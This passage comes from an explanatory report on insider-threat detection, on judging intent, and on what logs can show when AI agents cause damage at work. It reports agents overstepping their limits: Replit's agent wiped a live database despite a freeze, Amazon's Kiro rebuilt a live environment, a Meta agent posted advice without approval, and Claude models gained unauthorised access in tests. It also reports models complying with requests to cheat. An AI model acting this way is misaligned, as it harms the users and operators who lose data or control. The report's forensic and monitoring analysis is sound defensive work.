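AI agents make baselines less useful because their ordinary work is fast, varied and possible at any hour. Suppose the claims handler's agent works under her name, updating addresses at 2 a.m. and opening 200 files in a few minutes. The software will probably flag her in the first week for both the volume and the hour. After some months, her baseline may include this activity, and a thief who copies 200 files at night through her account would then look normal too.

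Giving the agent its own account keeps the two histories apart but only partly solves the problem, because an agent's tasks can vary. It might update addresses on Monday and summarise contracts on Tuesday, whereas a backup program does the same thing every night. Comparing the agent with its peers is also difficult. Facade describes people by their meetings and managers, which agents don't have. Kantchelian and colleagues say that this approach doesn't work for agents and leave open how to describe them.

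Uber's monitoring compares what an agent does with what its user asked for. If a user asks for a summary of a support ticket and the agent reads the user's login keys, the mismatch is suspicious regardless of the agent's past behavior. A cheap language model screens each session and passes doubtful ones to a second model, which can look up company policies and the code of the tools involved. The system processes over 10,000 sessions a day.

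On a benchmark that Uber built from its own experience, the system caught 28 of 42 attacks and raised no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks. In daily use, human reviewers judged 49 percent of its alerts false. Many of these came from ordinary sessions where an agent worked through a large body of code. Another 17 percent of alerts were for real but harmless attacks, mostly by Uber's own security testers. The 49 percent is a share of alerts, so the system may still flag only a tiny fraction of innocent sessions.

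### Unusual is not the same as guilty

The remaining 34 percent of Uber's alerts were for real problems, most often exposed credentials that staff had usually shared by accident. So even a correct alert does not necessarily mean that someone intended harm.

An anomaly score measures how hard an event was to predict. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) examines a language model that processes each working day as text. The day's score is the average of −log p over the pieces of text the model has to predict, where p is the probability it gave to the piece that came next. A high score means the model predicted the day's text poorly.

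Some of that surprise comes from facts about the worker, such as department and personality ratings, which were in the text and counted towards the score. Angdembay compared insiders' days of misuse in CERT with the same people's normal days. The misuse day had the higher score 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When the score counted only behaviour, the figure rose to 85 percent. Even then, attaching another worker's profile to identical behaviour raised the score, so it can penalise people for having an uncommon job.

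If the claims handler opens 200 files in a day, the score could be the same whether she is selling them or handling claims after a flood. Deliberate misuse can also look ordinary, and Kantchelian and colleagues concede that Facade can't detect a rogue employee who opens files relevant to her own work. Investigators have to gather evidence of intent after the alarm.

An alarm can even implicate the victim of an attack. Flynt gave ten language models simulated logs in which an attacker tricked an employee over the phone and then logged in as that employee. The better models cleared the account's owner, while the weaker ones detected the attack but were wrong about the owner's part in it. Flynt also tested a common remedy for false alarms, waiting for two separate warning signs before escalating a case. This rule excluded the simulation's careless employee, who had left a password in some code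 and shown no other sign of trouble.

### What monitoring costs

If an analyst needs an hour to review each alarm, the 109 monthly alarms in the worked example take up most of one person's month. The 2,000 monthly alarms from a detector with the same error rate every day would need about a dozen analysts. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. *Rising From the Ashes* (Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues, 2026) lists insider-threat detection among the defences held back because they require too much human effort, and argues that AI agents could take over much of the work. However, an agent that reviews alarms needs access to employees' records, so it is also an insider that needs monitoring.

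Privacy law limits what an employer may collect. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights held that Romania had failed to protect the privacy of a man whose employer read his messages on a work chat account. The judges said courts should consider whether the employer gave warning, how far the monitoring went and whether a less intrusive method was available. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also bars employers from collecting more personal data than they need for their stated purpose. Behaviour analytics is hard to reconcile with that rule because it has to record everyone's ordinary work to establish what is normal. US law is generally more permissive, although New York requires private employers that monitor email or internet use to notify new staff in writing.

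Some companies set their own limits on monitoring. Google's system ignores the content of documents, private meetings, personal accounts and general web browsing. Uber's collects much more, including employees' prompts to AI tools, and keeps the data for 13 months. But Uber removes passwords and keys where it can and lets only security staff see the records.

False alarms can also damage employees' trust, though this is harder to measure. A detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of honest staff each month would flag about 11 percent of them at least once a year if its errors were random. More probably, it would repeatedly flag the same people, those with odd hours or unusual jobs, and they might reasonably conclude that their employer distrusts them. Google checks that certain categories of employees aren't over-represented among the people Facade flags, and it explains its methods to staff.

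## How can a person's deliberate act be told from a mistake?

Suppose the insurer's software flags the claims handler because her account copied 200 customer files to a USB drive one Thursday evening. The investigator first has to check whether she was the one using the account. If she copied the files, what she did before and afterwards may help show why.

### Signs of intent and their innocent explanations

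Concealment is usually the strongest sign that an act was deliberate. If the claims handler renamed the files "holiday photos" and then cleared the laptop's record of the copying, it is hard to believe that she picked the wrong folder. But people also hide things for ordinary reasons. She might encrypt files because the privacy policy requires it, or delete copies because she has just realised that she shouldn't have made them. Deleting them is evidence that she knew afterwards that something was wrong, but only weak evidence of what she knew when she made them. Concealment that she prepared before the copying is therefore stronger evidence of intent.

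In their legitimate work, honest staff commonly used some of the 76 evasion techniques that MITRE's *Identifying and Reverse Engineering Data-Driven Cyber Risk Indicators* describes. Researchers identified the techniques by interviewing over 150 other employees after an experiment.

Someone who breaks a rule again after a warning can't easily claim ignorance. If a manager told the claims handler in March not to take files home and she did it again in April, she probably knew she was breaking a rule. She may still have meant no harm, particularly if she had a deadline she couldn't otherwise meet or saw her colleagues doing the same.

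Access unrelated to the job is harder to judge because the log seldom records the reason for it. Sohaib Akhter and his twin brother Muneeb worked for a company that maintained a website for filing workplace discrimination complaints with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. According to the Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*, Muneeb asked Sohaib on 1 February 2025 for the password of someone who had filed a complaint. Sohaib looked it up in the database, and someone then used it to get into that person's email. Technical support could explain the database query but not the email access. Less suspicious cases often have an ordinary explanation, such as covering for a colleague on leave. An investigator can check by asking which claim or support request the access was for.

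Timing is another clue. Channel Insider's *IP Thieves An Insider Job* reports that more than half of the people who steal intellectual property do so within a month of leaving the company. Close to 65 percent had already accepted a job with a competitor or started their own business. These figures are old and appear to come from *Behavioral Risk Indicators of Malicious Insider Theft of Intellectual Property*, a 2011 paper from the security company Symantec. They also don't show how many of the people who leave a company steal from it. Most presumably steal nothing, and many copy files in their last month because they want their payslips or have to write handover notes.

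Thieves often gather files in one place before removing them, because it is quicker to move one compressed archive than 200 separate documents. An employee changing laptops or preparing for an audit does the same. The choice of files can help distinguish theft from ordinary work. If the claims handler's archive contains her own open claims, she may have wanted to work at home, but that would not explain well why she had gathered files on the insurer's most valuable customers from every region.

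### How much a sign should count

A sign is useful only to the extent that it is more common in deliberate cases than in innocent ones. In terms of odds,

odds after the sign = odds before × P(sign | deliberate) / P(sign | innocent)

In the earlier worked example, about one alarm in eleven was right, or odds of roughly 1 to 10. Suppose clearing logs is five times as common among misusers as among innocent people who trigger an alarm. If the person behind an alarm has cleared logs, the odds rise to 1 to 2, or a probability of 33 percent. A second, unrelated sign of the same strength would raise them to 5 to 2, or about 71 percent.

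That multiplication works only if the two signs are unrelated, apart from any link through guilt. An honest employee who has resigned may gather her files, copy them and stay late to finish, all because she is leaving. An investigator who counts these as three separate reasons for suspicion will be far too confident. The ratios are also mostly guesses. MITRE (2024), which has run experiments on insiders since 2008, warns that there are "no silver bullets" and that many signs that seem important have little diagnostic value.

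### Sixty-one employees with the same task

One of those experiments compared people who had the same task but different reasons for doing it. *Human Behavior, Insider Threat, and Awareness* (Caputo, Stephens and colleagues, 2009) describes the design and findings. Caputo, Maloof and Stephens (2009) called the results preliminary in *Detecting Insider Theft of Trade Secrets*.

The team recruited 61 MITRE employees, including administrative, technical and managerial staff, and randomly gave each a benign or a malicious role. In both roles, they had fallen into financial difficulty. The malicious role was to accept a better-paid job that required them to bring inside information about a sensitive contract. The benign role was to research a topic for a high-profile team, where exceptional work would earn them a promotion. Participants had ten hours over seven days to search the company's internal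 network and the internet on a monitored laptop, and they handed in their findings on a CD. They thought they were testing software that blocks keystroke logging. The person running the sessions didn't know the hypotheses, so couldn't reveal them to participants.

The malicious group ran more searches, downloaded as many documents as they could find and tended to hand them over whole, while the benign group was more likely to select and organise the material. Malicious participants delivered an average of 375 megabytes, compared with 69 for benign participants. The malicious group also split the work into more sessions and sometimes opened a search engine's stored copies of pages, which Caputo and colleagues interpret as attempts to avoid the monitoring. Benign participants showed no significant signs of evasion.

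Permission checks would not have separated the groups, because the study concerned insiders who misuse information they are allowed to access. The groups differed in how they searched and what they kept. But an average gap of more than fivefold doesn't give a cut-off for judging individuals, since a few very large collections could account for much of it. Some of the gap may also reflect the assignment more than dishonesty, because someone seeking a promotion for exceptional work has reason to produce a tidy summary, while a new employer may prefer the documents themselves. The participants were also acting on instructions, with no risk of prison, and used borrowed laptops that contained none of their ordinary work.

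MITRE ran a larger experiment in 2021, with 150 employees on a live corporate network. *Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024) describes three groups. One sent internal information to a government customer as part of an ordinary job, and another sent it to a competitor. The third also sent it to a competitor, but its members were experts in cyber attack and defence. Sensors recorded participants during the week of the task and the weeks before and after, so that their behaviour could be compared with their usual work. MITRE concluded that anomaly detection and data-loss tools were "not helpful for detecting insider risk". It identified combinations of signs that it considers useful, but its summary gives no error rates for them. The finding is a problem for companies that rely on those two kinds of software, because sending a file to a customer can look almost the same as sending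 it to a competitor.

### Warnings and decoys

A company can set up its systems so that honest and dishonest employees are likely to respond differently, rather than wait for signs of intent to appear.

One way to tell them apart is to show a warning that the user must override. When the claims handler tries to copy the files, she could see a message that they contain customers' medical details and that company policy forbids taking them home. To continue, she has to type a reason. The system stores the wording of the warning, the time and her answer. If she picked the wrong folder, she can cancel, and the mistake does no harm. If she continues, she can't easily claim that she was unaware of the rule, and awareness separates recklessness from negligence.

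The investigator can check her answer. If she types "needed for Friday's audit" and there is no audit, the lie is better evidence of a deliberate act than the copying. Canceling and then sending the files in batches small enough to avoid the warning is also suspicious, because someone who has just learned of a mistake doesn't need to get around the rule. But someone in a hurry might do the same, so it doesn't establish that she wanted to hurt the insurer.

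Warnings lose their value as evidence when people see them all the time. If a warning appears 50 times a week, an employee will probably click through without reading it, and the record will show only that it was on the screen. A warning can also alert a thief, who may then switch to photographing the screen.

A decoy is a file or record that no honest task requires. The insurer could add a folder of invented customers to its claims system and set an alert for when anyone opens it. It could also add an invented customer, with an email address it monitors, to its real customer list. If advertising arrives at that address, the list has probably leaked, though the email alone won't show who took it or whether they meant to. The FBI's staged request to police sergeant Nathan Van Buren worked similarly, because the FBI knew he had no police reason for the search.

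Decoys should raise far fewer false alarms than behaviour analytics, but they will still raise some. Backup programs and virus scanners open files whatever they contain. An AI assistant might open a decoy while answering an ordinary question, and the log could then show the employee's name. People also open files out of curiosity. If the insurer called its decoy "redundancy list", it would mostly catch staff worried about their jobs.

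A better decoy requires a second step. The insurer could leave a fake password in a document and watch for anyone who tries to log in with it. Someone could find the document by accident, but would have to decide to use a password that nobody gave them. The investigator would still have to rule out an outsider using the employee's account.

### The Akhter brothers' 96 databases

In some cases, the signs taken together make a mistake implausible. The Akhter brothers' employer fired them in an online meeting on 18 February 2025, after discovering that Sohaib had a criminal conviction. The company provided software to more than 45 US federal agencies and hosted data for some of them. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) describes in detail what followed.

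- At about 4:50 p.m., the company disabled Sohaib's account, so his attempt to log in five minutes later failed. Muneeb still had a connection.
- At 4:56, Muneeb blocked other users from connecting to or changing a government database, then deleted it.
- At 4:58, he deleted a database belonging to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).
- At 4:59, he asked an AI tool how to clear system logs after deleting databases.
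- At 5:14, Sohaib said aloud that "they're gonna probably raid this place", and Muneeb replied that he would clean up.
- At 5:44, Muneeb asked the AI tool how to clear the logs on a Windows server.
- By 5:52, he had deleted about 96 databases.

The 5:44 question would prove little by itself, because administrators also clear server logs for innocent reasons. The 4:59 question is much harder to explain innocently, because it mentions the deletions and came a minute after one of them. Blocking other users first is also strong evidence of intent, since someone who deletes a database by mistake has no reason to keep colleagues out of it beforehand. The AI questions suggest that Muneeb didn't know how to clear logs, but they don't suggest that he was unaware of doing wrong.

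The indictment attributes the deletions to Muneeb. Its evidence against Sohaib is a failed login and his remarks about a raid and about cleaning up at "the other house". A log of database commands could not have shown whether Sohaib was part of the plan. The Department of Justice's later press release says the brothers deleted the databases over several hours, whereas the indictment puts the deletions within one hour and names only Muneeb. An investigator who relied on the press release could blame the wrong brother for individual commands.

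Muneeb pleaded guilty to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud on 15 April 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. On 7 May a jury convicted Sohaib of password trafficking, illegal possession of firearms and conspiracy to commit computer fraud. The case page, which the department updated in July, lists a sentencing hearing for 16 December 2026. Some of the damage may be permanent, as The Record, citing Bloomberg, reports that some agencies lost every public-records request received between 14 and 18 February.

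### Sensitive files in ChatGPT

The case of Madhu Gottumukkala, the acting CISA director who reportedly uploaded contracting documents to ChatGPT, is much less clear. Politico reported on 27 January 2026 that he had uploaded them the previous summer. The documents were unclassified but marked "for official use only", according to SC Media's *CISA acting director reportedly uploaded sensitive documents to ChatGPT*, and the uploads set off several automated security warnings. DHS, which includes CISA, prohibited most employees from using the chatbot, but he had an exception.

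Gottumukkala presumably meant to upload the documents, since people rarely attach a file to a chatbot by accident. The public evidence doesn't show that he meant to break a rule or knew he was breaking one. CISA told Hansen, a reporter at MeriTalk, that he had permission to use ChatGPT "with DHS controls in place" and that his use was short-term and limited. Whether the permission covered these documents depends on its terms. Senator Grassley (2026) asked for those terms in a letter of 5 February, along with any guidance Gottumukkala had received and the findings of the department's internal review.

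The markings on the documents gave him a reason to stop and think. The warnings might be stronger evidence, but the reports don't establish whether they appeared on his screen or only reached security staff. CISA says he last used ChatGPT in mid-July, while Politico put some of the warnings in the first week of August. Continuing to upload after he had seen a warning, or after the exception had ended, would suggest recklessness or a knowing breach, but uploads within the exception might have broken no rule.

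Nothing in these reports suggests that he hid the uploads. He reportedly went over them with senior officials during the department's review, though someone under review has little choice. Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026) reported that the government moved him to a job at DHS headquarters in late February. The reassignment is poor evidence of intent, because an agency can move a senior official for many reasons.

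### Leaving the dishonest part to the machine

Muneeb Akhter typed a specific question, but people who delegate a whole task to AI can be much vaguer and may get a dishonest result without asking for one. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested how this vagueness affects people's willingness to cheat.

Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported the numbers, earning one US cent for each point they reported, so they could make more money by lying. In the first study, some of the 597 participants reported the numbers themselves, and others instructed a simple computer program to report for them. In the second study, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate, and about half did. The results were almost the same in both studies.

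| Who reported, and how | What the participant chose | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Each number | 95% |
| A program following rules | Which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples | A set of examples that was honest, sometimes inflated or all sixes | About 50% |
| A program pursuing a goal | A point on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

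Köbis and colleagues attribute the drop to plausible deniability. A participant who turns a dial towards profit can tell herself that she only set a priority, whereas one who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" has plainly ordered a lie.

In the experiment too, the researchers had to infer intent from a vague act. They counted people in the goal condition as honest only if they chose "maximize accuracy", so someone one setting away counted as a partial cheat even if she was unsure what the program would do. The result still held when the researchers changed the labels to refer only to how much the program should prioritise profit. The effect is probably real, but the 15 percent figure depends on treating every other setting as a request to cheat. The stakes were also tiny, at most 60 cents.

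Instructions in ordinary language, which are closer to how the claims handler uses her agent, produced less cheating than the dial. In another study, 390 people wrote instructions for a human or an AI model to report the rolls, and about a quarter of the instructions asked for some dishonesty. There was no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked other people. But across this study and a similar one about tax, human agents followed only about 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat fully, while the models followed about 60 to 95 percent. The models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old by late 2026, and newer ones may refuse more often. When a model complies, the investigator loses a potential witness, because a colleague might have refused the dishonest request and could later have described it.

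Köbis and colleagues note that delegation to machines may also leave more evidence than delegation to people, as it did when Muneeb typed his questions. But a stored instruction may still be ambiguous. Suppose a manager at the insurer tells an agent to "close as many claims as possible this month", and the agent rejects hundreds of valid ones. The instruction could have come from a careless manager or from one who wanted the rejections without having to order them. Her later actions are better evidence of her intent. If she saw the complaints arrive and left the instruction in place, she at least accepted the result.

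### When the computer is wrong

All these methods assume that something really happened. The British Post Office made that assumption with terrible results. From 1999 it installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon recorded more cash than a branch held, the Post Office generally demanded that the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch, make up the difference. It also prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data, about 700 of which the Post Office brought itself.

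In 2019 the High Court found that faults in Horizon had caused false shortfalls on many occasions, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament passed a law in 2024 that overturned hundreds more. By then some people had been to prison. A public inquiry reported in 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

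Several of the usual signs of intent were misleading in the Post Office cases. Subpostmasters who couldn't explain a shortfall still had to settle the accounts before they could keep trading. Some recorded cash they didn't have because they were afraid of losing their branch, and prosecutors treated the false entries as an attempt to hide theft. Recurring shortfalls looked like repeated theft, although a persistent software fault would have had the same effect. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, pleaded guilty to false accounting over a shortfall of about £36,000, although the Post Office's own investigator had found no evidence of theft.

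English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and the Post Office failed to disclose evidence of Horizon's faults. The number of cases also gave the Post Office a clue. When many people with clean records show the same irregularity after a new system is introduced, the system is a more likely cause than widespread theft. For a similar reason, Google's Facade ignores odd events that several colleagues share.

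An investigator should also look for evidence of the loss outside the system that reported it. In a Horizon case, that meant asking where the supposedly stolen money had gone. At the insurer, it means checking whether the 200 files are on the USB drive before asking the claims handler why she took them.

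## When an AI agent causes damage at work, what can the records show?

An AI agent at the insurer deletes a shared folder called "Originals", which held the only copies of some customers' letters. Before asking whether the deletion was deliberate, the investigator has to establish who or what gave the command. Whether the investigator can do so may depend on which credentials the company chose for the agent months earlier.

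### One deletion, three log entries

The quickest way to set up an agent is to let it work as the claims handler. It might use the token from her own login, or run on her laptop and use whatever sessions are open there. The document system then records the deletion like this:

```
2026-11-12 14:03:07 user=claims.handler action=delete folder=/claims/originals result=ok
```

The entry would be identical if she had deleted the folder by hand. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo warn in NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, that an agent with a user's local account can impersonate that user. This undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who did something so that they can't credibly deny it. A claims handler can't show that the agent deleted the folder, even if it did, and she could also blame the agent for a deletion she made herself. Other traces sometimes help, since no human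 deletes 40 folders in a second, but a single deletion leaves no such clue.

Alternatively, the agent might use a service account, which belongs to a piece of software rather than a person. The IT department may already have one with suitable permissions, so it reuses that:

```
2026-11-12 14:03:07 user=svc-claims-automation action=delete folder=/claims/originals result=ok
```

Software probably deleted the folder, but the entry no longer identifies the claims handler. If a backup program and several agents share the account, the investigator also can't tell which of them acted. Putting an agent on an existing service account is a common shortcut. Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, imagines a team that does this with a purchasing agent to meet a deadline. Two weeks later, auditors find that the agent has placed orders beyond its authority and changed suppliers' bank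 details. The evidence consists of chat traces, fragments of prompts and tool logs, none of which alone shows clearly what happened.

With a token that identifies both the claims handler and the agent, the entry could look like this:

```
2026-11-12 14:03:07 user=claims.handler actor=records-agent-3 action=delete folder=/claims/originals result=ok
```

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, set out how to create such a token. Their specification, known as RFC 8693, builds on OAuth, the standard for delegated access that Drift used. The agent's software sends two tokens to the company's authorisation server, the system that issues tokens. One represents the claims handler and the other represents the agent. The server checks whether this agent may act for her, then issues a new token and signs it cryptographically so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. The part that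 matters to an investigator is short:

```
{ "sub": "claims.handler", "act": { "sub": "records-agent-3" } }
```

The "sub" (subject) claim identifies the person whose authority the agent is using, and the "act" (actor) claim identifies the agent.

A company can adopt the standard and still have logs that don't identify the agent. The standard also allows impersonation, in which the new token has no actor claim and looks just like one the claims handler obtained herself. Even if the token identifies the agent, the document system has to copy that information into its log. A system built before agents were common may record only the subject, which would produce the first entry again.

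A thief might also be able to use the agent's token, as with the tokens stolen from Drift, so the third entry shows that somebody used the token, but not necessarily the agent. Fisher and Galluzzo recommend short-lived tokens and Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which requires the sender to prove with each request that it holds a matching secret key. With this method, a thief who copied only the token couldn't use it.

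The entry becomes harder to interpret when one agent gives part of a job to another. RFC 8693 lets a token list earlier actors inside the current one, so the entry for the deletion could name a clean-up agent, the records agent that called it and the claims handler. Systems should treat the earlier names as information only, not as a basis for deciding access. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that the standard has no shared rules for preserving or checking such a chain. One company's server might keep every name while another's drops all but the last. The paper proposes six formats. Some disclose the whole chain, and others disclose only part of it because a company may not want a supplier to see which internal systems handled a request.

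McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, identifies a more basic gap. Different types of token have no consistent way to represent the actor or classify what kind of thing it is. An investigator could therefore find "records-agent-3" in the log and still not know whether it was an AI agent or a script. Both documents are drafts for discussion, so a company can't assume its suppliers' systems will follow them.

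### The records behind the entry

Even the best log entry is consistent with most of the five histories in the customer-list example, which range from a deliberate order to a rule that the agent ignored. Telling them apart requires several other records.

| What to keep | What it can help establish |
|---|---|
| The user's request and the company's standing instructions to the agent | Whether anyone asked for the deletion, and how clearly |
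| Everything the agent read, including emails, files and search results | Whether it had received the relevant rule, and whether hidden text told it to delete the folder |
| Each tool call, with its exact inputs and the result that came back | What the agent did, in what order, and what information it had at each step |
| Each approval, with the text that was on the screen | What a person could have known when they clicked "allow" |
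| The model's version and settings, and its descriptions of the tools | Which system to examine or test afterwards |
| The model's outputs, with any reasoning it wrote before acting | How it described the task before anyone knew there was a problem |

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has a minimum list of what to record that includes prompts, outputs, tool calls and the queries sent to a search system. A query alone may not be enough to show what the agent read. If the agent searched for "retention policy" and somebody rewrote that policy the next day, repeating the search would return a text the agent never saw. The company needs a copy of the original search results, or a reliable way to recover the old version.

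The results an agent receives from its tools matter as much as the commands it issues. Before deleting "Originals", the agent might have checked whether the archive held copies, and a faulty search tool might have returned a result showing that it did. The agent would look reckless if the insurer had kept only the commands. The search result makes the deletion look more like a reasonable step based on bad information, and it lets the insurer know to fix the search tool.

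Approvals, like warnings, are weaker evidence when people see too many of them, which Fisher and Galluzzo call consent fatigue. A record that the claims handler approved the deletion at 14:02 is stronger evidence if it includes the wording she saw, and weaker if she had approved 60 other requests that afternoon.

US government guidance now uses a classification that depends on these records. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though parts may suit companies that only use them. It calls AI "super intelligence", the administration's current term. It defines a "control incident" as one where an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's policies or security measures. An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker told the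 agent to take it. Under this definition, an agent that deletes a folder because of hidden text in a letter is following instructions, even though they came from an outsider.

The insurer therefore can't classify the deletion without knowing what the agent had read. If the insurer kept the agent's commands but not the letters, there may have been an instruction that no one has found. An uninstructed action could also meet the definition whether it was a misreading or a knowing breach, so the definition doesn't settle which it was.

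Stored records can reveal incidents that nobody noticed at the time, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) illustrates. In four security tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. The organisations' logs could have shown an intruder but not those instructions, which were in the transcripts (the stored text of each run).

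Anthropic found three of the incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a group of transcripts that also involved internet access, and in August 2026 staff found a fourth incident there, dating from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The search was thorough by ordinary standards, although the final review relied on a model from the same family as those under investigation. Without the transcripts, the January incident would have been very hard to reconstruct seven months later.

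Few insurers could run a search on that scale, and keeping everything also creates risks. The transcripts of an agent that handles claims would contain customers' medical letters and perhaps passwords. Fisher and Galluzzo list logs among the places where companies leave keys and tokens exposed. Access to the transcripts therefore has to be limited, and the agent itself should be unable to alter them. Otherwise an agent with administrative privileges could damage the evidence of its own actions, either because an attacker instructed it to or because it deleted too much while trying to free up disk space.

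Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks how better identification of agents affects the people behind them. A token that links every action of an agent to the claims handler makes a deletion easier to trace, but it also creates a detailed history of her working day. If other companies' systems receive the token, they also receive some of that history.

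### NIST's work on agent identity is unfinished

In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlined a possible project for NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds sample systems from commercially available products. NIST took comments until 2 April on what companies need and on how to identify agents, authorise and audit what they do, ensure non-repudiation and limit prompt injection. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*).

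The August post, which drew on those comments, argues that each agent should have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system operating it, and that existing standards such as OAuth already provide most of what a company needs to start. The insurer can therefore stop agents from using staff passwords without waiting for new technology. Consumer services have a harder problem. A bank has little control over which agent a customer chooses, and may be unable to tell the agent from the customer if they share a password.

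NIST finalised its guidelines on protecting access tokens from theft and misuse on 15 September, and continued its series on agents in late October with Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. But the main project was still at an early stage in mid-November. Its web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, had a summary of the comments and a resource hub, and NCCoE was still asking for views on the project's scope and whether a demonstration was the right approach. In a conference talk that month, Galluzzo said that a demonstration project was planned.

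The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops OAuth and other internet standards, is working on the same problem. Flanagan reports that its San Francisco meeting included a session called Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT). This was a "birds of a feather" session, which the task force uses to gauge interest in a subject before deciding whether to set up a formal group. She found much of the discussion familiar because the task force has dealt with delegation and accountability for decades.

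A company that deploys agents in late 2026 can therefore record who delegated what, but it has to choose much of the format itself. This is manageable while an agent stays within the company's systems, but when it uses a supplier's service, an investigator may have to match two sets of logs that identify the agent differently.

### Replit's agent and the frozen database

The best-known case of an agent destroying data involved Replit, whose AI agent writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using the agent to build an application. He had told it to make no further changes without his permission, but it then ran a command that wiped his live database. Okta, which sells identity software, dates the deletion to 18 July and says it destroyed 1,206 records about executives.

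Lemkin published screenshots of his conversation with the agent, including his instructions and its later statement that it had broken them. They leave little doubt that the agent ran the command and that he had asked it to stop. But they don't show exactly what text the underlying model received when it chose the command, because an agent's software may shorten or drop older messages in a long session to make room for new ones.

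Lemkin blamed the agent for ignoring the freeze. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company began separating development databases from live ones. Okta blames authorisation that relies on people's consent, arguing that it can't keep up with the speed of agents, and recommends rules that a system enforces in real time. Okta sells that kind of product, but a rule denying the agent permission to delete live data would have saved the records.

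None of this shows why the agent ran the command. The freeze instruction may no longer have been in the text the model received, which would make the deletion closer to an accident. The model may have received the instruction but classified the command as a repair that the freeze didn't cover. It may also have misidentified the live database, which is more likely when one agent can access both live and non-live databases. Or it may have correctly represented both the freeze and the database's live status, and still run the command. The model's complete input at that step would rule out at least some of these explanations. Replit's remedy works for all of them.

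### Amazon's outage and the meaning of user error

Amazon's coding agent Kiro rebuilt an environment (the computing resources that a piece of software runs on) instead of making a routine change, which caused a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services in December 2025. After the Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026, Amazon replied that it had affected only one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one region.

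Amazon called the cause user error rather than AI error. An engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, and the company argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual command. It added safeguards, including mandatory peer review before anyone gets access to live systems. The Financial Times' sources said that the AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that in this case the engineer hadn't needed a second person's approval.

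Amazon hasn't published its logs. If Kiro used the engineer's permissions, an entry for the deletion might have shown only the engineer's role, as in the claims handler's first log entry. Amazon's investigators presumably had other records, since nobody disputes that Kiro was involved.

"User error" reasonably explains why the deletion was possible, but it explains much less well why it happened. An engineer with the same excessive permissions might have made the routine change without ever thinking of deleting anything. To know whether the agent made a difference, Amazon would need to compare the engineer's request with the options Kiro considered and the information it had about the environment. Rebuilding from scratch is a normal way to fix a test system, so Kiro may have mistaken a live environment for a disposable one. Or it may have identified the environment correctly but given too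 little weight to the interruption, or the engineer's instruction may have suggested a rebuild. Tighter permissions would have helped in all three cases, but clearer labels on live systems would help only in the first.

Amazon also sells Kiro, so it has a reason to prefer an explanation in which Kiro isn't at fault. The explanation may still be correct, but outsiders can't test it without the records.

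### Bad advice at Meta

An incident at Meta in March 2026 is harder to capture in access logs, because a person appears to have carried out the damaging step. According to The Information, an employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer asked an AI agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. The employee followed the advice, and for about two hours large amounts of company and user data were open to staff who weren't supposed to see it.

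A log of the change that exposed the data would most likely identify only the employee who made it. An actor claim wouldn't have helped, because the employee was using their own access. The agent's part would appear in the forum post and the transcript of its exchange with the engineer, so an investigator who started from the access log would have to ask the employee where the idea came from. Meta confirmed the incident and said nobody had mishandled user data. A spokesperson told The Verge that the agent had only answered a question, and that the problem wouldn't have arisen if the employee who acted on the answer had known better or checked it.

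That defence is fair about the exposure, because the employee had a chance to check the advice, much as they would with a colleague's suggestion. But it doesn't fully account for the post, which the agent published without the engineer's approval. Perhaps the agent took "analyse this question" to include replying to it, or it had instructions to reply whenever it could. The public accounts also don't make clear whether the advice was wrong or the employee applied it badly. The original request, the agent's standing instructions and the text of the post would do much to answer these questions.

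### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

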